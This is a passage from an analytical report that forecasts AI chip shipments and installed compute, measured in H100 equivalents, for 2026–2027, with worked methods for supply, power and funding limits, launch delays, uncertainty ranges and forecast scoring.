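| US Commerce Department | 200,000 in total | | 70,000–160,000 |
| Epoch AI's choice | 200,000 | 600,000 | 530,000 |

The H100e column uses the middle of Epoch AI's performance ranges, except in Epoch AI's own row. The SemiAnalysis and Bernstein estimates differ by only 15% in the number of chips but by more than 40% in compute, because a 910C counts for more than twice as much compute as a 910B.

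Epoch AI favors SemiAnalysis because its work is more detailed, and gives a 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000 H100e. That interval excludes Bernstein's figures, which is hard to justify when the main evidence is other people's estimates. A range of 300,000 to 650,000 would be safer. The quarterly figure of 132,000 is probably just the annual estimate of 530,000 divided by four, so it adds no information.

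The Commerce Department's figure may cover only chips made entirely within China. Until the United States tightened export controls, Huawei also used TSMC processor dies and foreign HBM. If that explains why the figure is low, it is more relevant to 2027 than the higher figures, because Huawei will have to make future chips without those foreign parts. Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to double its 910C output in 2026.

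Chips from Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, are easier to count because the company's annual report includes unit sales. It sold 117,436 chips in 2025. Epoch AI subtracts about 7,200 cheap chips for small devices, which leaves 110,000 Siyuan 590s, or 29,000 H100e. Bloomberg reports a target of 500,000 units for 2026. Even if Cambricon meets that target, the total would be only about 130,000 H100e, assuming each chip is as fast as the 590.

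### Broadcom's 10 gigawatts in 2027

Broadcom's forecasts now extend further than Nvidia's. Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* (2026) reports that the company expects AI revenue of about $115 billion in fiscal 2027, which began in November 2026, and $230 billion in fiscal 2028. Broadcom's CEO, Hock Tan, told analysts in September that the company would ship $350 billion of AI semiconductors over the two years, which he associated with 30 gigawatts of computing capacity. Dividing that capacity in proportion to revenue gives about 10 gigawatts in fiscal 2027 and 20 in fiscal 2028.

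XPUs made up 73% of Broadcom's AI revenue in the August quarter. The same share of $115 billion is $84 billion, which would buy 16 million H100e at the v7's price of $5,200 per H100e. That is 1.6 million H100e per gigawatt, a little below the 1.8 to 2.0 million for Rubin, so the revenue and gigawatt figures are at least consistent.

The price is the weakest part of this estimate. Other customers may pay more per chip than Google, while newer TPUs may cost less per H100e. Millward reports that Broadcom doesn't supply memory to its customers. If that includes HBM, Epoch AI's price is too high for this purpose, and the same revenue represents more chips.

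Broadcom says it has secured the supply for 2027, but claims only a "line of sight" to the 2028 figure. Tan described the outlook as cautious and said Broadcom could ship significantly more. He was less sure that customers could install the chips on time, because of memory shortages and unfinished buildings. He added that the 30 gigawatts need not all be running within the two years. The 10 gigawatts is therefore a reasonable central estimate of 2027 shipments, but not of the compute installed that year.

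### One chip in several announcements

Much of Broadcom's 10 gigawatts also appears in other companies' plans. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in March that Tan expected Anthropic to buy 1 gigawatt of Google's TPUs in 2026 and more than 3 in 2027. A forecaster who added together Broadcom's orders, Google's TPU plans and Anthropic's compute announcements could count the same gigawatt three times.

Successive announcements from one company can also overlap. In June, according to AllMind's *AVGO Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), Broadcom described an April agreement giving Anthropic another 5 gigawatts starting in 2027. This may include some or all of the 3 gigawatts Tan mentioned in March. On the same call, Broadcom said OpenAI's 1.3 gigawatts for 2027 were part of a 10-gigawatt deal that runs to 2029. Broadcom has since arranged financing with Apollo and Blackstone for more than 20 gigawatts for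 Anthropic and OpenAI by the end of 2028, which probably includes much of the same capacity.

The simplest remedy is to count each chip once, when its maker ships it, and to use announcements from cloud companies and AI labs only to decide who will use it. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) takes a similar approach, counting clusters by operator and leaving out their tenants. Epoch AI has assigned ownership of all TPUs to Google, but plans to revisit this as Broadcom starts selling them to others.

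OpenAI's deals with Nvidia (10 gigawatts), Broadcom (10) and AMD (6) total 26 gigawatts. The deals cover different chips, so adding them together counts nothing twice. But OpenAI's Stargate project was on course for only a little over 9 gigawatts by 2029. Unless OpenAI finds far more sites, the three suppliers are partly competing for the same data center space.

### Imposing a common supply limit

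The estimates so far give this total, in millions of H100e shipped:

| | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 18 | 52 |
| Broadcom's customers | 8 | 16 |
| AMD, Amazon and Huawei | 4 | 11 |
| Total | 30 | 79 |

The Broadcom row uses fiscal years and the v7's price for every XPU. The last row assumes the three makers' combined shipments grow 2.5-fold a year, in line with the whole market, from their late-2025 level.

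A simple sum like this assumes every maker gets all the components it wants. Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints* estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and HBM in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced processor wafers. They could get more wafers by outbidding phone and PC makers, but they had few other buyers to outbid for packaging and HBM. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) puts their share of packaging lower, at 80% to 85%, after TSMC expanded. It forecasts that the HBM shortage will last through 2027.

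To apply a common limit, a forecaster converts every maker's plan into the scarce input and compares the sum with supply:

wafers needed = sum of (planned packages ÷ packages per wafer)

fraction of plans that fit = wafers available ÷ wafers needed

Suppose that four makers have these plans for one year (the plans and the packages per wafer are invented):

| | Planned packages | Packages per CoWoS wafer | Wafers needed | Planned H100e |
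|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 8 million | 10 | 800,000 | 70 million |
| Google | 6 million | 20 | 300,000 | 19 million |
| AMD | 1 million | 10 | 100,000 | 10 million |
| Amazon | 3 million | 30 | 100,000 | 4 million |
| Total | | | 1.3 million | 103 million |

If TSMC can package only 1.04 million wafers, that covers 80% of the wafers in the companies' plans. Cutting every company's wafers by the same percentage gives about 83 million H100e. If Nvidia gets all its wafers first, the others get 48% of theirs and the total is 86 million. If the others have priority instead, the total is 81 million. The world total varies by only about 6%, but the combined total for the three rivals ranges from 16 to 33 million. Forecasters therefore need to know who gets priority to estimate compute for Google or Anthropic, but not to estimate the world total.

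HBM needs the same calculation, and the tighter of the two limits applies. Neither limit covers Chinese makers, which now depend mostly on domestic factories. Epoch AI assumes that a chip goes into packaging about eight weeks before it ships, so a year's shipments use capacity from roughly the previous November through October. When capacity is growing quickly, the total for those months can be noticeably lower than the calendar-year total.

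The allocation for 2026 is hard to determine. Epoch AI's sources put TSMC's packaging capacity at 65,000 to 75,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and 90,000 to 110,000 a year later, or about 1 million wafers over 2026. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Alone Has TSMC’s Advanced Packaging Lines Booked for Several Years Ahead* relays a DigiTimes report that Nvidia had booked 800,000 to 850,000 of them. That would leave its rivals with around a fifth of the wafers, although they provide 40% of the compute in the table above. Nvidia may have booked more than it will use, or some of its wafers may go to outside packaging firms that the capacity estimate doesn't include.

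Rivals can also get packaging elsewhere. Wccftech reports that Google will use Intel's packaging for its next TPU, which would ease the limit on CoWoS but not the one on HBM.

For 2027, the Nvidia estimate already accounts for supply limits, and Broadcom says it has secured the supply it needs. The 11 million H100e for AMD, Amazon and Huawei is the least certain part of the total because it extrapolates a trend without evidence that the components exist. Halving it would reduce world shipments to about 74 million H100e, which seems a better central estimate than 79 million.

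## From shipments to installed compute

Makers may ship about 30 million H100e in 2026 and 74 million in 2027. Two equations turn those shipments into installed compute:

installed compute = last year's installed compute × (1 − retirement rate) + chips switched on

chips switched on = chips waiting at the start of the year + shipments − chips waiting at the end

The retirement rate is the fraction of last year's stock that owners take out of service. Waiting chips are chips that makers have sold but nobody has started using.

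Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold roughly 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were running by then if chips take one quarter to go from sale to operation, or about 12 million if they take two.

For later years, the number waiting depends on how much of a year's output ships near the end of it. When shipments grow smoothly by 2.5 times a year, the last quarter accounts for 34% of the year's total and the last two quarters for 61%. With a one-quarter delay and an assumed retirement rate of 5%, the calculation in millions of H100e is:

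| | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Installed at the start of the year | 16 | 39 |
| Retired | 1 | 2 |
| Waiting at the start | 4 | 10 |
| Shipped | 30 | 74 |
| Waiting at the end | 10 | 25 |
| Switched on | 24 | 59 |
| Installed at the end of the year | 39 | 96 |

Lengthening the delay from one quarter to two would lower the 2027 figure from 96 million to about 77 million, whereas raising the retirement rate from 5% to 20% would lower it only to 88 million. The delay therefore deserves much more attention than the retirement rate in forecasts through 2027.

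Real shipments are less smooth than this. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled in the third quarter of 2026, to 2 million H100e. Jumps like that late in the year leave more chips uninstalled at year-end.

### How long accelerators last

Epoch AI puts the typical lifespan at three to six years. Much of the case for the low end of that range concerns the hardware's economic value. In *The hidden menace behind Big Tech's AI arms race* (Tully, 2026), a partner at the investment firm Research Affiliates says the hardware can be worthless in as little as three years. The investor Michael Burry estimated that large technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, according to Fortune (2025). Amazon shortened the accounting life of some of its servers from six years to five in January 2025, but IntuitionLabs points out that accounting schedules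 are not estimates of physical life.

The evidence that chips last a long time is anecdotal, but it concerns machines that are still running. Goedecke cites Google's claim to have eight-year-old TPUs in full use, and a February 2026 statement by the head of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, that it had never retired a server with A100s, the Nvidia chip released in 2020. Both companies benefit if investors believe that chips last, but customers do still pay for old ones. In October 2026 a Goldman Sachs trader noted that even A100s still rented for a considerable price, according to Wallstreetcn.

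The cost of electricity alone gives owners little reason to switch off an old chip. An H100 that needs 2 kilowatts, including its share of the building's power use, uses about 14 cents of electricity an hour at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour. Epoch AI assumes a rental price of $1.20 to $1.50 an hour for Meta's cloud contracts in late 2025, so rents would have to fall by about 90% before the electricity cost more than the chip earned.

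When power is short, retiring chips early can raise installed compute. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) argues that an operator with a fixed power supply may replace old chips early because new ones earn several times as much per kilowatt. A gigawatt could run about 0.5 million H100e of H100s or, if the hall can cool them, 1.8 million H100e of Rubins. A forecaster who increases the retirement rate because power is short therefore also has to increase the number of chips switched on.

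How much the lifetime matters depends on growth. With steady growth of *g* times a year, the share of all chips ever shipped that are more than *L* years old is *g*^(−*L*):

| Yearly growth in shipments | Older than 3 years | Older than 4 years | Older than 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 6% | 3% | 0.4% |
| 1.25 times | 51% | 41% | 26% |

It would take years of slow growth to reach the second row, but a shorter lifetime would already make the stock much smaller by 2030. Suppose, as an illustration rather than a forecast, that shipments stay at 74 million H100e a year after 2027. At the end of 2027, assuming a three-year life instead of six removes only the roughly 7 million H100e that makers had sold by the end of 2024, or about 5% of the total. At the end of 2030, it removes everything sold through 2027, leaving a stock of 222 million instead of 339 million, or 35% less. If shipments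 never grew again, the stock would level off at yearly shipments multiplied by the lifetime.

### From delivery to operation

There is little direct evidence on the delay. Epoch AI models it as half a quarter to two quarters, with a median of about one quarter. The cloud company CoreWeave reported that installation took about three months in 2025 and had cut this to weeks by the end of the year. Nvidia can also book a sale when a server maker receives the chips, in which case the delay includes the time needed to assemble and ship the servers.

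New designs can take longer to install. In early 2025, overheating reportedly delayed many GB200 installations for months after cloud companies had received the racks. Epoch AI knows of no comparable problem with the GB300, and Rubin seems to have been installed quickly.

An average delay also hides variation between chips, which matters when sales grow fast. Suppose two-thirds of chips wait a year and the rest start at once, so the average wait is eight months. If the compute sold each year grows 2.5-fold annually, 60% of compute ever sold is running. A forecaster who applied an eight-month delay to every chip would estimate 54%.

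The best documented case of chips left uninstalled for lack of power is Amazon's. TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026) relays a Business Insider report on internal Amazon emails. According to the emails, Amazon expected to receive $5 billion of GB300 racks in August and about $3 billion more every month after that. Amazon was keeping racks in warehouses because some sites had room for them but not enough electricity. One team complained that it had no clear forecast of when the racks would be installed. An Amazon spokesperson called the storage "best business practice".

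At $4 million a rack, the deliveries from August to December come to about 4,250 racks, or 0.8 million H100e. Even if Amazon stored all of them until January, they would make up only 8% of the 10 million H100e that an ordinary one-quarter delay leaves not yet installed at the end of 2026. The emails are good evidence of a power shortage at Amazon, but they don't justify assuming a longer delay worldwide.

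*AI芯片越造越多，数据中心电却不够用*, 卜's summary of a Bloomberg column, gives a broader figure of nearly $350 billion for assets that AI companies own but have not yet put to use. If these were all GB300 racks, they would hold about 16 million H100e. The total presumably includes half-finished buildings, so the number of idle chips should be well below that.

### Power and buildings

Dividing the forecast new power capacity by the power each H100e needs gives a limit on compute. With the mix of chips estimated for each year, an H100e needs roughly 0.93 kilowatts in 2026 and 0.63 in 2027, as Rubin replaces Blackwell. At those rates, the 2026 shipments require about 28 gigawatts and the 2027 shipments about 46. Nvidia's densest site design, which caps the power of each GPU, would lower the 2027 figure to around 32 gigawatts.

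The International Energy Agency (IEA) projects much slower growth, with the electricity use of all data centers rising from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 950 in 2030. The increase of 465 terawatt-hours is an average of 53 gigawatts, or about 76 gigawatts of capacity if sites run at 70% of their maximum. Even if all of that capacity went to Rubins, it would support only 133 million more H100e by 2030. The chips shipped in 2026 and 2027 alone would use nearly all of it at full rated power.

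The two forecasts can't both be right unless a great many chips sit idle or run far below their rating. The IEA's may be too low. The capacity of specialized AI sites more than tripled in 18 months, according to the agency's own satellite tracking. Amazon alone has 44 gigawatts in development in the United States, on top of 13.9 gigawatts in operation, according to figures from the research firm Cleanview reported by Wallstreetcn. But a project in development may be years from opening, and the IEA expects bottlenecks to hold back the more aggressive near-term scenarios.

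Trackers that count individual projects disagree just as sharply. Sightline Climate expected 12 gigawatts to open in the United States in 2026 but found only 5 under construction. At 0.93 kilowatts per H100e, those figures correspond to about 13 million and 5 million H100e. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) reply in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* that the two largest cloud companies alone had more than 5 gigawatts under construction. In the previous six months, SemiAnalysis, which published the article, had changed its own forecast for the end of 2026 by about 1% for the cloud companies' own buildings and by less than 5% for rented ones. SemiAnalysis sells that forecast and so has an interest in discrediting the alternatives, but its objection to counting announcements is sound, because in April the Texas grid operator had requests for more than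 410 gigawatts, nearly five times the state's record demand.

SemiAnalysis also documents delays at specific projects. A New Jersey site for the cloud company Nebius was due to have 100 megawatts by the end of 2025 but had about 25 running in mid-December. Oracle told investors that a campus in New Mexico would be ready in the first half of 2027, but SemiAnalysis expects first power in 2029 because the site depends on a gas pipeline that has no permit. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that it can take four years or more to go from buying land to delivering a data center. For 2027, a forecaster should therefore count only sites with construction under way and a firm source of power, and place newer announcements in 2028 or later.

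Waiting for a grid connection is often the slowest step. In November 2025, Fortune reported that data centers in Santa Clara stood empty for lack of electricity, and a spokesman for the data center owner Digital Realty said three years was a typical wait in most of the United States. In August 2026, Texas ordered an audit of every data center project seeking a connection. According to Data Center World, BloombergNEF thought the audit put 49.8 gigawatts at risk, about a fifth of the US pipeline. Some developers are building gas plants on site instead. The IEA expects these plants to supply 15 to 27 gigawatts by 2030, enough to power 26 to 47 million H100e of Rubins, though only about a fifth of the US gas projects had started clearing land or building.

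Morgan Stanley's estimate is the easiest to apply. According to 卜, the bank expects that by 2028 the US will lack about a third of the power needed to run the chips in its sales forecast. If a third of the chips due to start in 2027 had no power, installed compute at the end of that year would be about 77 million H100e instead of 96 million, the same as with two quarters of delay instead of one.

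### Funding

The limit from funding works the same way:

H100e limit = capital spending on AI ÷ capital cost per H100e

The cost has to include the building, which we assume is $12 million per megawatt. With Morgan Stanley's rack prices, a GB300 then costs about $36,000 per H100e and a Rubin about $19,000, making the average roughly $30,000 in 2026 and $20,000 in 2027. Costs from existing sites are a poor guide. For example, Epoch AI puts Amazon's New Carlisle campus, which uses older Trainium2 chips, at $35 billion for 700,000 H100e, or $50,000 each.

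The IEA reports that the largest technology companies spent over $400 billion in 2025 and expects them to spend 75% more in 2026, or about $700 billion. Epoch AI finds that five of these companies own 71% of the world's AI compute. If their share of spending is the same, the world total for 2026 is close to $1 trillion, enough for 33 million H100e. Some of that money goes to other things, including buildings for later years, so there is little margin over the 30 million H100e expected to ship. But buyers have already paid for most of the year's chips, so funding has not been the limit so far.

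The shipments expected in 2027 would cost about $1.5 trillion. If spending keeps growing by 70% a year, it will reach $1.7 trillion that year, enough to buy 85 million H100e. If it stays at $1 trillion, it will buy only 50 million.

Companies increasingly have to borrow that money. In the 12 months to mid-2026, Amazon's free cash flow was minus $7.6 billion, and its head of AI infrastructure expects it to stay negative for the next few years. Amazon was also trying to sell about $8 billion of Blackwell chips to a debt-funded company and rent them back, which raises cash without adding compute. Nvidia has guaranteed $105 billion of OpenAI's lease payments to support the developer SB Energy, which has contracts for 8.8 gigawatts but operates no data centers.

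Lenders ultimately depend on what customers pay for AI. Spread over five years, $1.5 trillion of hardware and buildings costs $300 billion a year before electricity, staff or profit. That is six times the $50 billion OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026. Revenue has grown quickly enough to keep investors interested. Anthropic's annualized revenue, for example, rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was reportedly approaching $45 billion by May. But if capital spending kept growing by 70% a year, it would exceed $8 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI notes that $1 trillion is already almost 1% of world output, and thinks growth on that scale would be possible only if AI greatly accelerated the economy.

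### Which limit binds in which year

The view that chips are the bottleneck has good support for 2026 and some for 2027. The IEA and Epoch AI both expect the HBM shortage to last through at least 2027. Voltgrid News' *Amazon Reportedly Tests Trainium Outside AWS, Sales From Late 2027* (2026) cites the supply of TSMC's 3-nanometer wafers as the limit on Amazon's chip. If SemiAnalysis is right that the serious data center projects are mostly on schedule, data centers will have room for the chips that are made.

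Bain's *AI Data Center Forecast* (2026) takes the opposite view, that access to power now limits growth even as shortages of GPUs and construction capacity ease. A shortage of either chips or power would raise rental prices, so high prices don't show which is scarce. Idle equipment is better evidence. Racks in a warehouse suggest a power shortage, while powered halls with no racks would suggest a chip shortage. Amazon's case gives some support to both views, since a company is unlikely to buy racks before it can power them unless it expects them to be hard to get later.

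Most likely, chips will limit the world total in 2026, with power shortages at particular sites, and power and buildings will become the tighter limit during 2027. The power needed by each year's shipments rises by about two-thirds from 2026 to 2027, and many of the sites that could supply it are late or have not started. From 2028, funding looks like the tightest limit. Chip suppliers and power companies will have had several years to expand by then, but Rubin Ultra may cost no less per H100e than Rubin, in which case $1.5 trillion would again buy only about 75 million H100e.

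For each year, a forecaster should use the lowest of the three limits rather than make a separate deduction for each. Epoch AI points out that companies can't keep buying chips they can't install, so a lasting power shortage eventually reduces chip sales too. A forecast counts the same shortage twice if it lowers shipments for lack of power and then assumes that a third of the remaining chips sit in warehouses for the same reason.

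## Allowing for delay and putting ranges on the forecast

The estimate of 96 million H100e installed at the end of 2027 assumes that makers deliver roughly what they have announced, on schedule. In the forecast, a delay means a later first quarter of shipments, a weaker specification means fewer H100e per package, and a volume shortfall means fewer packages.

Nvidia's Blackwell chips fell behind schedule. In May 2024 the company told analysts that production shipments would start in its second fiscal quarter and ramp up in the third, which ended in October, according to CIO Dive. In early August, *Nvidia's upcoming AI chips reportedly face delay of 3 months or more* (Wong, 2024) relayed a report that design flaws were delaying the chips. Later that month, Nvidia confirmed that it had changed the mask, the stencil for printing the chip's circuits, because too few chips worked. It moved the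 ramp to the quarter ending in January 2025. Until the fix, Nvidia had made Blackwell only in small batches, according to heise online's *Blackwell*.

Fortune (2024) nevertheless described the new date as in line with Nvidia's plans, because the company had earlier promised shipments only for the second half of the year. Blackwell was on time by that promise but a quarter late by the one from May. A record of slippage should use the most precise date the company gave, because a company can meet a vague target even when its schedule slips.

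The H100 had a mild specification slip. AnandTech (2022) reported that the first systems would use a plug-in card rated at 800 teraflops in FP16, and that the 1,000-teraflops version for purpose-built servers would follow later in the year. Using the 1,000-teraflops figure for those first shipments would have overstated each chip's speed by 25%. The reported cut from four dies to two in Rubin Ultra would be a much larger, permanent slip.

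Intel missed a modest 2024 sales target of $500 million for its Gaudi accelerators, then forecast 200,000 to 250,000 Gaudi 3 chips for 2025, each with specifications roughly equal to an H100's. It wrote off $361 million of Gaudi inventory in mid-2025, and Epoch AI doubts that it met the forecast. Weak demand seems to have kept Gaudi volumes low, whereas Nomura blamed supply when it cut its 2026 estimate for Rubin.

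### The record of four launches

| Product | Nvidia's promise | First volume quarter | Slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100) | third quarter of 2022, made in March 2022 | November 2022 to January 2023 | about one quarter |
| Blackwell (B200) | ramp in August to October 2024, made in May 2024 | November 2024 to January 2025 | one quarter |
| Blackwell Ultra (B300) | 2025, made in March 2025 | May to July 2025 | none |
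| Rubin | second half of 2026, made in March 2025 | August to October 2026 | none |

The quarter Nvidia promised for Hopper comes from insideHPC (2022). Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia shipped about 6,100 H100s in that quarter, compared with 215,000 of the older A100s, so counting the first few deliveries as the launch would hide the delay.

Two late launches out of four are very weak evidence of how often Nvidia is late. If a forecaster starts with no view on the true rate and uses only these four cases, the 90% range runs from 19% to 81%. The rate of long delays is even harder to estimate. Even if 40% of launches slipped by more than one quarter, there would be a 13% chance of seeing no such delay in four launches.

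These promises were also easier to keep than the ones a forecast to 2030 depends on. Nvidia made three of them less than a year ahead, and Blackwell Ultra was an upgrade of a chip already in production. The table also leaves out products that have disappeared from the roadmap, such as the Rubin CPX.

Student's t distribution, which has fatter tails than the normal curve, is a standard way to widen a range for a small sample. Slips of 0, 0, 1 and 1 quarters average half a quarter, with a standard deviation of 0.58. A normal curve would put 90% of future slips within about 0.9 quarters of that average. The t distribution, with an allowance for uncertainty in the average, widens this to 1.5 quarters, so the late end of the range is a two-quarter delay.

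Nvidia rarely ships early, so most of the extra width belongs on the late side. For a product still two years away, such as Feynman, a reasonable starting point is a 35% chance that it arrives on time, 35% that it is one quarter late, 20% that it is two or three quarters late, and 10% that it is at least a year late. These weights imply an average delay of a little over one quarter. They are a judgment, and four cases are too few to test them well.

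### What replaces a late chip

A delay usually costs much less compute than the late chip would have supplied, because the maker sells more of the previous model. When Blackwell slipped, Nvidia told analysts that Hopper shipments would increase in the second half of its fiscal year, according to Data Center Dynamics. Its data center revenue for that year still rose 2.4-fold. The loss is therefore a difference:

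compute lost = H100e the late chip would have supplied − H100e of the older chips made instead

Suppose the delay pushed Blackwell's first $11 billion of sales back by a quarter, and Nvidia sold $11 billion of Hoppers in the meantime. At Epoch AI's prices, $11 billion buys 300,000 Blackwells (0.75 million H100e) or 390,000 Hoppers (0.39 million H100e). The delay therefore reduced the compute sold by about 0.36 million H100e, or 5% of all the compute chipmakers had sold by the end of 2024. Deducting the whole Blackwell shipment, without counting the Hoppers sold in its place, would double the estimated loss.

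The missing compute stays missing, but it matters less as the stock grows. A 5% loss becomes 2.5% once the stock has doubled.

Suppose that volume shipments of Rubin Ultra slip by a year, from the end of 2027 to the end of 2028. Suppose also that Rubin Ultra would have taken half the silicon in Nvidia's 2028 output (an invented share), and that this half is enough for 4 million Rubins.

| Planned Rubin Ultra | Packages lost | Rubins made instead | Rated H100e lost |
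|---|---|---|---|
| Two dies | 4 million | 4 million | none |
| Four dies, if silicon limits output | 2 million | 4 million | none |
| Four dies, if the number of packages limits output | 4 million | 4 million | 35 million |

Deleting the two-die Rubin Ultra from the forecast would remove 35 million H100e, half of Nvidia's expected shipments for the year. If buyers got a substitute, there would be no loss in rated compute. They would still lose the faster memory, and if that memory made training 16% faster, the loss in delivered training speed would equal about 6 million H100e. The last row is an upper limit and is unlikely to apply, because a four-die package also needs twice the memory stacks and much more packaging capacity.

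A one-year delay to Rubin would have mattered far more. In 2027, Nvidia would have shipped Blackwells at 2.5 H100e each instead of about 5.5 million Rubins at 8.8, reducing its shipments that year by roughly 34 million H100e, or two-thirds. Delays therefore matter most for chips that bring a large gain per unit of silicon, which on the current roadmap means Feynman.

Replacing a delayed chip with an older one also takes time. Epoch AI assumes that processor wafers enter the supply chain about 12 weeks before the finished chips are sold, so a maker that finds a fault a month before launch can't make up that quarter's shortfall unless it has kept the old chip in production.

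### From single figures to a range

Each uncertain input needs a median and a spread. A 90% factor is a convenient way to state the spread. If the median is 10 million packages and the factor is 1.5, there is a 90% chance that the true number lies between 6.7 and 15 million. This method treats overestimates and underestimates by the same ratio as equally likely, which suits quantities that grow by multiplication. The log-normal distribution has this property. Epoch AI adopted it for AMD and TPU prices in January 2026, although the change had only a minor effect on the results, according to its changelog.

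When inputs multiply, their logarithms add. If the errors are independent, the variances of those logarithms add too, which gives a combined factor *F*:

ln *F* = √[(ln *f*₁)² + (ln *f*₂)² + (ln *f*₃)²]

If the factors are 1.3 for packages shipped, 1.5 for delivered performance per package and 1.2 for the fraction switched on, their natural logarithms are 0.262, 0.405 and 0.182. The squares of these logarithms add up to 0.267, whose square root is 0.516, so *F* is e^0.516, or about 1.7. With a median of 100 million H100e, the 90% range is 60 to 168 million.

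Extra research should go first to the input with the widest range, because it adds the most uncertainty to the result. Cutting that input's factor from 1.5 to 1.3 would narrow the combined factor to 1.5, while knowing the exact fraction switched on would narrow it only to 1.6.

Unlike this formula, Monte Carlo simulation can handle the sums, delays and limits that real forecasts also contain. The computer draws a value for each input from its distribution and runs the calculation. It repeats this 10,000 times and sorts the answers. The 500th and 9,500th answers mark the ends of the 90% range.

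Simulation also corrects a bias in the simple forecast, which takes the lowest central estimate for each year. That method is somewhat optimistic when the limits are close together, because at least one of them will probably turn out lower than its central estimate. Suppose that chips, power and funding would each allow a median of 80 million H100e in some year, with independent 90% ranges of about 53 million to 120 million. The lowest of the three medians is 80 million, but the median of the lowest limit is only about 65 million.

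### Errors that move together

If the three errors in the earlier example are always in the same direction, their factors multiply to 1.3 × 1.5 × 1.2, or about 2.3. This widens the range from 60 to 168 million H100e to 43 to 234 million. With a correlation of 0.5 between each pair of errors, the combined factor is about 2.0.

Forecast errors for Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon are likely to be correlated, partly because all four depend on TSMC and the same three HBM makers. A shortage at any of these suppliers can hurt all four companies at once. Suppose four makers of equal size each have a 90% factor of 1.5. If their errors are independent, high and low outcomes partly cancel, and the factor for the total is only about 1.2. If one shortage hits all four equally, the factor for the total stays at 1.5.

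The makers also depend on the same demand. A few cloud companies buy most of the chips, and disappointing AI revenue would make them cut orders from every maker. It would also make lenders more cautious about data centers, so chip shipments and data center construction would fall together.

Errors also persist from year to year. If each year's growth is uncertain by a factor of 1.2, independent errors combine to a factor of 1.4 over three years. If the forecaster has misjudged the growth rate, the same error repeats each year and the factor is 1.7. A forecast for 2030 that draws each year's growth independently will look much more certain than it should.

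Some errors offset each other, such as those in package size and package count when silicon is scarce. With a correlation of −0.5 between packages and performance, the combined factor in the example falls from 1.7 to 1.5. Assuming that all errors move together is therefore also wrong, although shared errors probably matter more for the world total.

The simplest way to include correlation is to draw one multiplier for supply and one for demand, apply both to every maker and year, and add a smaller separate error for each. The forecaster can also discard impossible draws. In Epoch AI's component model, there is about a 5% probability that four chip designers together used more HBM in 2025 than the world produced. Discarding such draws ties the makers' totals to a common supply.

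### Scenarios and distributions

A scenario describes one possible future with consistent inputs, such as one where Nvidia's Feynman chips are late and credit is scarce in 2028. It is easier to explain and criticize than a distribution, but it has no stated probability, and readers tend to assume one.

Low and high cases are especially easy to misread because their probability depends on whether the errors in the inputs move together. A forecaster might build the low case by setting every input at its 5th percentile, which gives 43 million H100e in the three-input example. The chance of a result that low is 5% if the errors move together, but only about 0.3% if they are independent.

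Scenarios are most useful for events that a smooth curve represents badly. Suppose there is a 10% chance that lenders stop funding data centers, and that installed compute would then end up lower than in any outcome where funding continues. The bottom of the overall 90% range has 5% of outcomes below it, so it falls at the median of the outcomes where funding stops. A forecast that leaves out this event will set the bottom of its range too high, however carefully the forecaster chooses the other inputs. A good compromise is to give each scenario a probability and a distribution, then draw from all of them in the same simulation.

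### Updating on news

A report should move a forecast more the likelier it is to appear if its claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a forecaster gave a one-year Kyber delay a 20% chance before July 2026, or odds of 1 to 4. TechNews' *SemiAnalysis 再爆 Kyber 延後，輝達否認* (2026) then covered both SemiAnalysis's report of the delay and Nvidia's denial. If such a report is six times as likely when the delay is real as when it isn't, the odds rise to 6 to 4, or a 60% chance.

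The denial should count for much less, since Nvidia has reason to issue one either way. If it would do so 80% of the time with a real delay and 95% of the time without one, the probability falls only to 56%. (All these inputs are guesses.)

The next step is to work out which input the news affects. The Kyber report concerns rack design and timing, and it barely changes the world total once substitution is taken into account. Good news can also have a smaller effect than it seems to. According to Wheatley, investors had wondered whether Nvidia would scrap its growth forecast for fiscal 2028 after Huang resigned. Nvidia raised the forecast instead, but the increase adds only 3% to expected revenue.

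A revision can also change the estimate of compute far more than the estimate of chip count. In January 2026, Epoch AI raised its estimate of total TPU compute by 36% but its estimate of the number of TPUs by only 5%, because it had concluded that Google moves to new generations faster than it had assumed. A forecaster who keeps a dated log of such changes, as Epoch AI does, can see whether the revisions keep going in one direction. If they do, the forecast should allow for another revision in that direction.

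### Scoring the result

A forecast is worth scoring only if the forecaster specified the quantity, unit, date and source in advance. Dean forecast that 18 million H100e would be available in 2025. If "available" means sold, the forecast was about 10% too low, since Epoch AI estimates that makers had sold roughly 20 million by the end of that year. If it means running, the forecast was 13% to 50% too high, depending on how long installation takes. The result also depends on how chips are converted to H100e.

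Two cases suggest that a forecast can use Nvidia's revenue guidance for the next quarter or two without reducing it, though it still has to allow for delays in Nvidia's launch dates. In August 2024, Nvidia expected several billion dollars of Blackwell revenue in the quarter to January 2025, and it earned $11 billion. In August 2026, it expected $20 billion from Rubin in the following quarter, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3*, and it earned almost exactly that.

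Ranges need a score that penalizes both missing the outcome and being needlessly wide. For a 90% range, the interval score does this:

score = ln(top ÷ bottom) + 20 × the logarithmic distance by which the outcome falls outside

Lower is better. Epoch AI's central estimate for Blackwell was 2.54 million packages through October 2025, and Nvidia disclosed 3 million. Three possible ranges around that estimate would have scored as follows:

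| 90% factor | Range | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 2.3–2.8 million | 1.6 |
| 1.2 | 2.1–3.05 million | 0.4 |
| 1.5 | 1.7–3.8 million | 0.8 |

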